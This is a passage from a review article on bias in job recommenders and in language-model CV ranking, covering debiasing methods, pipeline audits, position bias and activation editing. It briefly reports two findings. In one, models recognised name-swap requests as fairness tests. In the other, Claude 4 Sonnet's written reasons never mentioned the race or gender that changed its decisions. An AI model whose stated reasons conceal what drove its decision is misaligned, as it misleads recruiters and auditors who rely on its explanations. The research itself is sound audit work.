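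It is not clear why this works. The "biased" words are mostly ordinary terms for the occupation, such as "dental" and "patients" in dentist ads, so the score does not measure sexist wording in the usual sense. It is not obvious that sorting by it would make the results more relevant. The benefit shrank when the researchers re-ranked more than ten jobs.

The test was small and artificial. It used 2,085 advertisements for 14 occupations, with online biographies in place of CVs and every candidate renamed Bob or Alice. The researchers matched the share of women in each occupation to British figures, so nurses were mostly women and software engineers mostly men. Part of the accuracy gap could therefore exist because some occupations are easier to match than others.

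Kumar's team did not include adversarial debiasing in the comparison, so their experiment does not test their claim about aligned embeddings. The results for MUSE partly support it. When the adversary could no longer predict gender, the difference in recall between women and men was 0.028, only slightly below the original 0.033, but the gaps in pay and hours between the jobs recommended to them had almost disappeared. Removing gender information from a model can therefore nearly equalise the pay and hours of the jobs it recommends without equalising how well it predicts the jobs people take.

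### What job seekers want and what they expect

Whether a platform should close these gaps depends partly on what causes them. If women on average prefer a shorter commute to higher pay, a recommender should reflect this, because ignoring it would waste their time. But women may also apply for fewer well-paid jobs because they expect employers to turn them down. A recommender trained on their applications would then treat the effects of discrimination as a preference.

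Bied and colleagues set out the problem in a simple model. Applying for a job costs time and effort, and the applicant gets the job only with some probability. A person applies if:

benefit of the job over their current situation ≥ cost of applying / expected chance of being hired

Suppose a man and a woman both value a job at €500 more than their current situation, and applying takes effort that each values at €50. If the man expects a one in two chance of getting the job, it has to be worth at least €100 more than his current situation to justify the effort, so he applies. If the woman expects a one in twenty chance, it has to be worth at least €1,000 more, so she does not. They want the job equally, but the data contain an application only from the man.

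Her low expectation may be accurate, because employers do discriminate, or she may be underestimating her chances. Either way, the platform records only that she did not apply. Data on hires also reflect applicants' real chances, since the probability of a hire is the probability of an application multiplied by the real chance of success. Expectations matter less when applying is easy. In this model, if applying takes no effort, people apply for every job they would prefer to their current situation, so one-click applications may be a better guide to preferences than long forms.

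Even a real preference may result from unequal circumstances. For example, a mother may want a job near home because she does most of the childcare. Bied's team note that policymakers might want equal recommendations in such cases, even if they go against current preferences.

Islam and colleagues favor more intervention. They accept that women and men may have legitimately different career preferences, but argue that stereotypes and a lack of female role models also help explain why few women choose science and engineering. They add a penalty that pushes the system to recommend each career equally to both genders. In their Facebook data, women made up 27% of the people with a computer science major and 48% of the people for whom the debiased system ranked computer science first.

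Past behaviour alone cannot settle the dispute, because the same applications are consistent with both explanations. However, some gaps are hard to defend as preferences. The jobs MUSE recommended to women fitted their stated criteria less well than the jobs it recommended to men fitted theirs. It also recommended jobs farther from home to women than to men with the same criteria, although women applied to jobs closer to home. The platform could correct these gaps without overruling what women asked for.

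A more selective method would keep the differences that follow from people's search criteria and remove the rest. For example, if a woman asks for 20 hours a week, the system should respect that, but it should not infer from her number of children that she wants part-time work. The adversary used with MUSE instead penalises any information that reveals gender, including the job seeker's own requests. Bied's team leave a more selective version to future work.

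### Would people accept debiased recommendations?

If job seekers ignore debiased recommendations, a platform loses accuracy and inequality stays the same. Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI*, using college majors instead of jobs. They asked 202 students at a university in Maryland to rate 48 well-known items, such as books and films, then showed each student three recommended majors.

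The researchers randomly assigned students to one of two systems. The gender-aware system learned only from people of the student's own gender, and recommended computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. The debiased system learned from everyone and removed the gender direction from the embeddings, as in Islam's method. It recommended computer science to men and women at similar rates (4.8% and 4.1%).

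Students said whether they would consider each major as a possible future career, with "yes" scored as 1, "I don't know" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average score was 0.372 for the gender-aware system and 0.279 for the debiased one, a statistically significant drop of a quarter. Yet the debiased system had been slightly more accurate in an offline test, and only about 5% of the students disagreed with the statement that gender stereotypes in career choice are undesirable.

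Wang and colleagues suggest that students avoided majors they associated with the other gender. Acceptance averaged 0.23 for those majors, 0.364 for majors they associated with their own gender and 0.342 for majors they did not clearly associate with either. The difference came mainly from men, whose acceptance averaged 0.145 for majors they saw as female-dominated and 0.467 for those they saw as male-dominated. Women accepted both kinds at similar rates.

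This aversion can explain only a small part of the overall drop. Majors associated with the other gender made up 25% of recommendations from the debiased system and 15% from the gender-aware one. If acceptance falls from about 0.35 to 0.23 for 10 in every 100 recommendations, the average falls by about 0.012, while the actual drop was 0.093.

Another explanation is that the debiased system gave worse recommendations. The researchers had also removed the part of its model that favours popular majors, so it may have suggested more obscure ones. Both systems predicted people's real majors poorly from among 1,380 possibilities, with NDCG scores below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the offline test is weak evidence of which was better.

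The experiment also compared the debiased system with one that deliberately used gender, so it does not show how students would have reacted to an ordinary recommender that, like MUSE, never receives gender. Most of the students had already settled on a major, and only 18% were open to suggestions. Job seekers may be more willing to consider an unfamiliar option, though choosing a job also involves pay, location and qualifications, which the students did not have to think about.

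In a follow-up survey, 20 of the students rated ways to make debiased recommendations more acceptable. An explanation of how the system handles bias scored highest, at 4.2 out of 5, followed by offering the subject as a minor alongside their current major, at 4.1. Success stories about people of their own gender scored only 3.3, and one student objected that such stories make the underrepresented group look like an anomaly. This was a small survey of opinions, and the researchers did not test whether any of the changes would lead more students to accept a recommendation.

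## Can bias be reduced at every stage of the pipeline?

Platforms can correct bias at several stages of hiring, but a fair final stage cannot undo all the bias from earlier ones. The few experiments that combine corrections used past data, most of it unrelated to hiring. Schemes that cover the whole process are still proposals.

### How losses at retrieval carry through

Suppose 600 men and 400 women are qualified for a vacancy. Retrieval keeps 300 of the men and 100 of the women. The platform then re-ranks those 400 people and shows the recruiter a page of 20.

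| Stage | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Retrieved | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Page of 20, target taken from retrieved pool | 15 | 5 | 25% |
| Page of 20, target taken from qualified pool | 12 | 8 | 40% |

If the re-ranker's target is the share of women in the retrieved pool, a page with 25% women counts as "representative". But only 1.25% of the qualified women reached the page, compared with 2.5% of the qualified men. The selection-rate ratio is 0.5, the same as it was after retrieval.

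Basing the target on the qualified pool, as LinkedIn did, raises the ratio to 1. But the 300 qualified women whom retrieval missed still won't appear in the results. If retrieval dropped every woman with a career gap, none of the eight women on the page will have one. And 100 women can fill 40% of at most 250 places, so a longer list will fall short of the target.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (Wang and Joachims, 2022) notes that retrieval may leave too few relevant candidates from one group, and that later stages usually aim only to give each group a share in proportion to what retrieval returned.

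Smaller gaps can accumulate too, because the ratios at successive stages multiply:

overall ratio = retrieval ratio × shortlisting ratio × hiring ratio

Each ratio compares the women and men who reached that stage. If all three are 0.9, every stage passes the 80% rule, but the overall ratio is 0.73, so the whole process fails it. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from LinkedIn, therefore argue that auditing each model separately is not enough.

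Early losses also affect what later models learn. Fabris and colleagues point out that biased early decisions leave later stages with samples that misrepresent some groups. In the example, a model trained on the retrieved candidates would have data on three men for every woman.

### Correcting retrieval itself

Most fair-ranking methods are too slow for retrieval because they have to process every candidate. Wang and Joachims instead give each group its own cut-off. The platform retrieves the t highest-scoring people in a group, where t is the smallest number that satisfies:

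cautious estimate of qualified people among the top t ≥ target for that group

Suppose the platform wants to retrieve half of the qualified people in each group, which means 300 men and 200 women. It may find 300 qualified men in the top 400, but need the top 500 women to find 200 if the model is less accurate at ranking women. The platform uses past clicks, adjusted for position bias, to estimate how many of the people it retrieves are qualified. This estimate is lower when there is little data, so the platform also retrieves more people from groups with less data. Scoring the extra profiles in the next stage costs money, which gives the platform a reason to improve its model for those groups.

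Wang and Joachims tested two versions of this rule on web-search data with simulated clicks. The disadvantaged group consisted of pages that nobody had clicked on. Both versions consistently retrieved enough relevant pages from each group, and none of the simpler methods did.

The guarantee covers the average over many searches, so a single search may still return few women. The method also assumes that people click on relevant results whenever they notice them. But a recruiter may look at a qualified woman's profile and pass over her, and the method would then underestimate the number of qualified women.

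### Two fairness gates

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation in Candidate Recommender Systems with Fairness Gates*, Arafan, Graus and colleagues (2022) combined a correction to the training data with re-ranking, using records from an international recruitment company. They call each correction a "fairness gate", though neither gate tests for bias or stops an unfair list.

The first gate produces balanced training data. The researchers trained a generative adversarial network on the company's records of which candidates recruiters shortlisted or hired for each job. In this type of network, one model generates records and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers then generated records for equal numbers of men and women among both successful and unsuccessful candidates, and trained a ranking model on those records.

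This removes the overall link between gender and success, but it may not remove recruiters' preferences within each gender, because the invented successful women resemble the real women recruiters chose.

The trained model then scores real candidates, and the second gate re-ranks them using LinkedIn's method so that men and women alternate near the top.

To compare the gates, the researchers built five datasets with different proportions of men and women. For each dataset, they trained one model on the real records and another on synthetic records, then tested both on real candidates for jobs that neither model had seen. A lower NDKL means the list is closer to equal numbers of men and women.

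| Gender balance and training data | NDKL before re-ranking | NDKL after re-ranking | NDCG after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20, real | 0.366 | 0.200 | 0.384 |
| 80/20, synthetic | 0.358 | 0.197 | 0.693 |
| 55/45, real | 0.217 | 0.126 | 0.403 |
| 55/45, synthetic | 0.213 | 0.126 | 0.647 |
| 50/50, real | 0.213 | 0.124 | 0.403 |
| 50/50, synthetic | 0.206 | 0.124 | 0.633 |

Nearly all the improvement in fairness came from re-ranking. In the 80/20 datasets, synthetic data alone lowered NDKL by 0.008, re-ranking alone by 0.166, and the two together by 0.169. The lower values in the 50/50 rows do not show that balanced training data works, because the test lists were also balanced.

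NDKL could hardly have shown a benefit from combining the gates. If a re-ranker puts one man and one woman in each pair of places, it determines the list's gender pattern, and therefore its NDKL, regardless of the model's scores. Better training data can then change only which men and women fill the places, which the experiment did not measure.

Synthetic data raised NDCG much more, from 0.384 to 0.693 in the 80/20 datasets, an increase of 80%. (The paper gives 45% because it divides by the new value instead of the old one.) This doesn't show that ranking quality improved, because NDCG here measures how closely the re-ranked list matches the same model's original order, not how well it matches recruiters' choices. A model that ordered people at random could score well if its lists needed little re-ranking.

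Arafan and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also ran no statistical tests. They did not show the lists to recruiters, so the experiment provides no evidence about shortlists or hires.

The equal split can also overcorrect. If a pool contains 80 qualified men and 20 qualified women, a top ten with five of each includes about 6% of the men and 25% of the women. The researchers suggest that future systems adapt the target to each job.

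### Do several corrections add up?

*Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) tested nine corrections and 50 combinations of them on data about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing. Two corrections usually gave fairer results than one, but a single correction did better in 44% of comparisons. Adding a third did not clearly improve fairness and reduced predictive performance in 75% of comparisons.

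Some corrections work badly together. One combination appeared most often among the ten best results and another among the ten worst. Both used the same data correction and training method, and differed only in how they adjusted the finished predictions.

The gap between groups can also shrink while results get worse for both. In the income data, 13 single or combined corrections narrowed the gap between men and women in false negatives, meaning high earners whom the model classified as low earners. Ten of the 13 made this error more common for at least one gender. With three corrections, the models gave favourable predictions to more people overall, which would not help in hiring if the number of jobs is fixed. Ghai and colleagues studied yes-or-no predictions, so the size of these effects may differ for ranked lists.

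Whether corrections overshoot depends partly on how they work. Re-ranking to a 40% target stops at 40%, whatever corrections came before it, but a fixed bonus can overshoot. Suppose retrieval halves women's chances relative to men's, and the platform doubles women's chances at the next stage, so that equally qualified women and men are equally likely to reach the shortlist. If engineers later fix retrieval but forget to remove the bonus, qualified women become twice as likely as qualified men to reach it.

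Recruiters may also correct some of the bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters' selections from an AI system's recommendations were fairer by gender than the recommendations, though a gap remained.

Unfairness at two stages can cancel out. If women are selected at 0.8 times the rate of men at one stage and 1.25 times at the next, the overall ratio is 1. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes research that distinguishes local fairness, at every stage, from global fairness, at the final stage only. This example is globally fair but locally unfair. The equal final result does not compensate the women who dropped out at the first stage, because different women benefit at the second.

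### A proposal for checks that can stop a profile

In *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation*, Forster, Autischer and colleagues (2026) propose a conceptual framework for a system whose checks could block a profile or a recommendation. They have not evaluated the system as a whole.

In the first stage, a chatbot interviews a job seeker and turns the answers into a list of skills. It might record fewer skills for someone who writes cautiously or in a second language. To look for such bias, the researchers propose checking which skills each group has in past data, then changing the gendered words in an interview transcript to see whether the chatbot extracts different skills.

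A serious problem, such as a missing required field or a profile that misrepresents someone in a way connected to gender, would break a "hard constraint", and the profile could not proceed until someone corrected or reviewed it. Smaller problems would fall under "soft constraints". The system would log these and use them to set fairness thresholds for the next stage.

In the second stage, three software agents rank the possible matches separately. The candidate agent considers the person's skills and preferences, the company agent considers fit with the job, and the regulator agent considers fairness between groups. A voting rule then combines their rankings. One option is the Borda count, which gives points for each position:

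| Agent | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Job A | Job B | Job C |
| Company | Job A | Job C | Job B |
| Regulator | Job B | Job C | Job A |

Job A wins with four points to B's three. If the regulator's ranking counts double, B wins with five points to A's four. The weights therefore determine how much fairness matters, and Forster and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. If the combined ranking crosses a fairness threshold, the system would try other weights or voting rules before releasing it.

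Blocking profiles until they are corrected could disadvantage second-language speakers. If the chatbot makes more mistakes with them, more of their profiles will be held back while employers fill the jobs. Repeatedly changing the weights until a ranking passes could also produce a ranking that passes by chance. A test of the framework would need to measure both risks, though neither rules it out.

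### Tracing bias through a recruitment firm

In *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025), Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang studied a real recruitment firm. They interviewed two recruiters and a developer, then mapped how each step turns one piece of information into another, such as a CV into a score. Bias at one step can affect who gets a job only if a path on the map connects that step to the hiring decision. The study did not measure bias in the firm's results.

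The firm's AI matcher extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, removes gendered language and scores how well they match. It does not record employment dates, so it cannot penalise career gaps. The researchers concluded that gender bias could not pass through the matcher, provided that it removes gendered language successfully.

That condition may not hold, because the matcher still uses job titles, and replacing gendered words did little to hide gender in the CVs that Rus and colleagues studied.

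Even a perfectly neutral matcher would not prevent bias in two other decisions. A recruiter may favour men, perhaps because she assumes that the client wants a man, and the client may favour men when making the final choice.

The researchers found one way bias could still enter the matcher, through a multiplier that favours people who live near the employer. This could disadvantage groups that tend to live farther away. They recommend removing the multiplier, adapting it to the job or testing its effects in a simulation.

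The interviews also showed that the matcher did not use the recruiter's job description whenever the client's own version was available, which recruiters did not know. The firm checks the recruiter's description for biased language, but in those cases the check could not affect the match.

### Which stage should a platform measure first?

Retrieval is a good place to start, because later stages cannot recover the candidates it misses and platforms may keep no record of them. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, encountered this problem in an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. Its staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and send a shortlist to the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022, but nobody had recorded whom the searches left out.

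The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce. The auditors could not tell whether these people had not registered, searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them from the dataset.

Looking only at the final result would have missed other gaps. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of hires, a difference that was not statistically significant. But their chances of reaching the shortlist varied with the job:

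| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The data did not include skills or experience, so differences in qualifications may explain some of these gaps. The figure for hires is also uncertain because the agency did not systematically collect results from employers. Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of each gap came from the platform, the staff or the mix of candidates.

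Gaps change over time, so they need to be measured more than once. The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to reduce it. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, which alone would have halved the difference, but the difference fell by more than half.

A platform could measure retrieval by taking a random sample of the people it did not retrieve and asking recruiters to judge which are qualified without seeing their names. It could then count men and women at each later step and calculate the ratios. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends also checking whether software loses information when it reads CVs in different styles or languages. If a person's skills are missing from her profile, she will look unqualified in every later measurement.

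The largest gap between men and women may still arise when people choose candidates. Brännström and colleagues suspect that the recruiter's first selection and the client's final choice have the most influence at the firm they studied, because those steps follow the fewest rules. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that sources of bias are hard to isolate when a hiring system combines tools from several vendors. Counting men and women each time one tool or person passes candidates to the next would at least show where the gap opens, even if vendors keep their models secret.

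## Do language models rank candidates fairly, and can they be corrected?

Recent language models usually give similar scores to CVs that differ only in the candidate's name. Where researchers have found a gap, it more often favoured women and Black candidates than men and white candidates. Redacting names or editing a model's internal activity can reduce such gaps, but neither makes a ranking fair if career breaks, hobbies or other details that differ between groups also affect the scores.

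### Three ways to rank with a language model

Comparing embeddings is the way to rank candidates that takes the least computation. The platform ranks candidates by the cosine similarity between the embeddings of their CV and the job description, which is highest when the two embeddings point in the same direction. It can convert each CV once and reuse the result for every vacancy, which suits retrieval. But the name, hobbies and skills on a CV all go into the same embedding, so any of them can shift the similarity, and a recruiter cannot tell which one did. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wilson and Caliskan tested language-model retrieval of CVs in 2024 and found a significant preference for profiles associated with white people over those associated with Black people.

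A platform can instead show a language model the job description and one CV at a time, and ask for a score or a yes-or-no decision, so the other candidates cannot affect the answer. However, a model that scores from 1 to 10 gives many people the same score, so a single point gained or lost because of a name can decide who makes the shortlist. This method also costs more, because the model has to process the job description again for every candidate.

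The third way is to put the whole list of CVs into one prompt and ask for a ranking. The model reads the job description once and can compare candidates directly, but the result can depend on the order of the CVs in the prompt. This order effect resembles recruiters' position bias, but it occurs before any recruiter sees the list.

### The order of CVs in the prompt

Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, measured this effect with data from a recruitment platform. Each test list contained one candidate whom a recruiter had approved for the job and 14 candidates picked at random. They moved the approved candidate through all 15 positions and kept the others in the same order. The score for each test was 1 divided by the approved candidate's rank, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5.

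A small language model did well when the approved candidate came first in the prompt but much worse when the candidate came later. GLM-4, a commercial model with more than 100 billion parameters, did better overall, but it ranked the approved candidate lower when their CV was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at either end.

The labels on the CVs also mattered. A model that Du and Liu had fine-tuned (trained further) on recruitment data mainly favoured the CV labelled "A". It had seemed to favour the first CV, which always had that label, until they shuffled the labels.

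Their method, called L3TR, makes three changes to the fine-tuning:

- It gives the CVs random labels, so that the model cannot learn to associate a label with a good candidate.
- It numbers the words of every CV as if that CV came straight after the job description, so the last CV is no farther from the job description than the first.
- It lets most words in a CV interact only with words in the same CV. A few units of text at the start of each CV can interact with the whole prompt, and the model compares candidates through these.

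A further correction needs no training. It divides the probability the model gives to a label by the average probability of that label in other lists:

corrected score = probability of the label in this list / average probability of the label

If "A" gets 0.12 in this list and 0.10 on average, its corrected score is 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.2. If "F" gets 0.08 in this list and 0.05 on average, its corrected score is 1.6, so candidate F moves ahead of candidate A.

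With ordinary fine-tuning, the average result varied by 0.208 between the best and worst positions in the prompt, compared with 0.014 with L3TR. The three training changes also made the ranking more accurate, putting the approved candidate first in 80% of lists instead of 70%. Real shortlists are harder to rank because they contain several plausible candidates, whereas each test list contained one match and 14 random people.

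Du and Liu did not test whether L3TR makes rankings fairer between groups, but there is reason to expect that it could. In their tests, the CVs were sorted alphabetically by candidate name by default. Surnames late in the alphabet are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so a model that ranks earlier CVs higher could disadvantage those groups even if it made no use of ethnicity. Shuffling the CVs before each search would prevent this. Averaging the rankings from several shuffles would also reduce the role of luck for each candidate, but each extra shuffle means paying for another ranking.

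Order effects may be smaller in newer models and shorter lists. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five then-current models on lists of four applications. The application listed first gained 0.11 places on average.

### What happens when only the name changes?

The largest recent name-swap study is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026). They took about 6,000 real American job advertisements and created pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and gender. In each pair, one candidate had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Fourteen language models each judged 24,024 pairs, deciding separately for each candidate whether to offer a phone interview.

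GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment with 108 large American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, two had smaller gaps in the same direction that could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests, and four had no significant gap.

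Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' efforts to train models to behave well may have caused it. The evidence for the later models is strong, but the study's only model from before 2024 is GPT-3.5-turbo, which is not enough to establish how its whole generation behaved. The researchers also did not test the effect of training.

The average gap also does not show how often a name changed the decision. The last column of this table adds up the pairs in which only one of the two candidates got an interview.

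| Model | Candidates accepted | Average gap | Pairs with different decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.12 points, favours white names | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 3.01 points, favours Black names | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 0.16 points, not significant | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 0.14 points, not significant | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 53% | 0.67 points, favours Black names | 2.3% |

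GPT-oss-120b had almost no average gap between Black and white names, yet it reached different decisions on nearly 12% of pairs. It accepted only 13% of candidates, so more than 40% of those it accepted would have lost their interview under the other name. Because these losses were spread almost evenly between Black and white names, the model was fair to the groups on average even though it treated individuals arbitrarily.

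Some of these differences may have nothing to do with names, because language models can answer the same prompt differently even at their most predictable setting. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* that scores on a 10-point scale differed between identical prompts in 17% of cases.

The results for gender are similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while 10 of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender favoured women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku, which accepted about 25% of candidates. This implies that it accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.79, just below the 80% threshold.

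Hoffstedde and colleagues also found higher scores for female names in Japan, where few managers are women. They gave five models 60 CVs in a standard Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names. The gap was 0.16 points out of 10, and it was significant for four of the models but not for Llama 3.3 70B.

Vohra and Ravikiran found less evidence of bias. They used 12 base profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked the models to rate applications, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black names scored about 0.05 points higher than white names on a five-point scale, and acceptance rates differed by 0.2 percentage points. In a larger follow-up on ranking, any penalty for Black names was unlikely to exceed about 0.05 places. This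 is good evidence that any such penalty is small in these models, but only for the few kinds of CV tested.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Details of the prompt can lead a model to favour one group of candidates. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found almost no gap between groups with simple prompts that told the model not to discriminate. The study then added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's description, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

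The gap stayed about the same after the researchers edited Meta's description to delete phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the gap's direction. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A test with a single prompt can therefore miss a gap that another employer's prompt would produce.

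Whether a model can rate candidates as equal also affects how biased it appears. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, asked nine open models to choose between pairs of CVs with the same qualifications. When the models had to pick one, they mostly picked whichever came first, and the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 between ethnic groups, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

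Ties between otherwise identical CVs don't prove that a model is fair. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models always tied applications that differed only in a name, but they did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When the researchers asked what such requests were for, the models labelled 89% of them as fairness tests. A more informative test rotates the names across applications of different quality, so that each group has equally good applications overall. The models labelled only 2% of these requests as fairness tests.

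Researchers can also create a score gap by accident. In a reworded version of their test, Vohra and Ravikiran at first found that Black names scored 0.32 points lower than white names. The Black and white names had appeared on different applications, and when the researchers compared similar applications, the difference was 0.01.

The result can also depend on how a CV signals a person's group. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares signals such as dialect and explicit statements. A study using only one kind of signal would have reached a different conclusion from the majority about which group was favoured in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The paper covers several tasks, so the figures may differ for hiring.

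### Do instructions and explanations help?

Telling a model not to discriminate is easy but unreliable. Karvonen and Marks included such an instruction in every prompt and tried four versions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles, but gaps between groups still appeared once the prompts became realistic. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to ignore names and gender completely, the advantage for female names fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance.

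Asking models to explain their answers doesn't reliably reduce bias either. Across 18 models, Tan and colleagues found slightly larger gaps between groups on average when the models had to do this, although some models improved. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned either, so a recruiter who checked only the written reasons would not have noticed the bias.

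### What does redaction leave behind?

Removing the name eliminated nearly all of the gender gap in the Japanese study. This had to happen, because the CVs were otherwise identical. The result shows that the redaction software found the names, but not that redaction would equalise the scores of real men and women.

Redaction can also cause new problems. GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the candidate's name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored the same CV lower when it included a name, and others scored it higher. A platform that redacts only some of its CVs could therefore disadvantage candidates at random.

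Tan and colleagues tested whether language models can still infer ethnicity and gender from CVs after redaction. They wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, with languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. The models could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, using languages for ethnicity and hobbies and activities for gender.

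The details also affected the scores. A group's CVs got the top score for about 30% of jobs on average, and the best and worst of the eight groups differed by about 6 percentage points. The order of the groups was similar across models, with Chinese and Caucasian men near the top and Malay and Indian women near the bottom. Chance would produce some gap between the best and worst groups, but it does not explain why the order was similar across models.

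The models may have treated some of these details as useful for the job. Mandarin could help in a Singapore sales role, for example, even if the advertisement does not ask for it. Job relevance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations.

Chen and Xiao ran a similar test with Australian jobs but gave every candidate the same language. The models could still identify the candidate's background from activities and interests in about 76% of cases, yet the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. The results may differ from those in Singapore because of the languages, the choice of models or the measure. The measure could matter because a tiny difference in score can decide which CV comes top.

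*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) shows that gender was easy to recover from German CVs written by language models, even after the researchers had anonymised the CVs and replaced gendered words. This was because the models used a few ordinary words more often for one gender. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. Job seekers who let a language model write their CVs may therefore add clues to their gender without noticing.

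### Editing the model's internal activity

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. As a language model reads a CV, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers. The researchers edited these numbers in three steps:

1. They found a direction, u, for race and another for gender, much as Islam's team did for embeddings, by comparing the model's average activity for each group on artificial examples. They also adjusted for how much each number normally varies.
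2. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' averages along that direction.
3. Whenever the model read a real CV, they moved its activity, v, to that midpoint.

The edit is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If examples with white names average 4 along this direction and those with Black names average 2, the midpoint is 3. The edit sets every CV's value along this direction to 3 and leaves the other directions unchanged. Islam's method would set every value along it to 0. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the value to 0 badly damaged some models.

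The researchers tested the edit on four open models. In realistic prompts, it reduced the gaps in interview rates from as much as 11 percentage points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. Without the edit, the models also favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit worked when a college signalled race instead of a name, which is encouraging because the researchers had found the race direction from a separate set of examples.

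The edit mostly had little effect on general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points for three of the models and by 3.7 for the fourth. But MMLU does not measure whether a model picks good candidates. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, so the experiment cannot show whether the edited models still favored the best-qualified people. The edit also requires access to a model's internal activity, which employers who use a commercial model over the internet don't have.

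Fine-tuning is another way to change a model, but there is less evidence that it reduces group bias in ranking. Du and Liu's fine-tuning made rankings more accurate and less sensitive to order, but they left fairness to future work.

### Small changes in score can change a shortlist

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes an automated test for bias in the software that companies use to manage job applications. Most of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. A language model writes neutral CVs, then rewrites each one with different personal details but the same qualifications. An embedding model ranks all the versions, and the test compares the rankings.

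The example used five jobs, 100 invented candidates and nine rewritten versions of each CV. Average scores rose by only 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet candidates moved by four or five places on average, and 8% to 16% of the top ten changed. When many candidates have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can reorder them.

The test reported low risk and no failures, but it can miss important kinds of bias. It ranks each version of the CVs separately, so the older women compete only with one another. If the system took 0.05 off every older woman's score, their order would stay the same, but they would fall behind men in a real search. Comparing the versions' average scores would reveal this penalty.

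The test's version of the 80% rule has the same problem, because it measures how many of the original top ten remain after the rewrite instead of comparing the selection rates of two groups. The causes of the changes are also unclear, because most versions alter several details at once, such as age, disability and distance from work. The rewriting may also have moved some candidates. Rewriting the CVs without changing personal details would show how much movement comes from wording alone.

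### Does the same score under any name mean a fair ranking?

Like the paired audits of job boards, name swaps miss penalties for career gaps and other details that both CVs share.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally good at a job. Thirty of the women and ten of the men have a career gap, and the model takes one point off for a gap. Swapping names changes nobody's score, so the model passes a name-swap test. But a recruiter who contacts only the people with the full score will contact 90 men and 70 women, a selection-rate ratio of 0.78.

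The effect on average scores is:

difference between groups = effect of the detail × difference in how common it is

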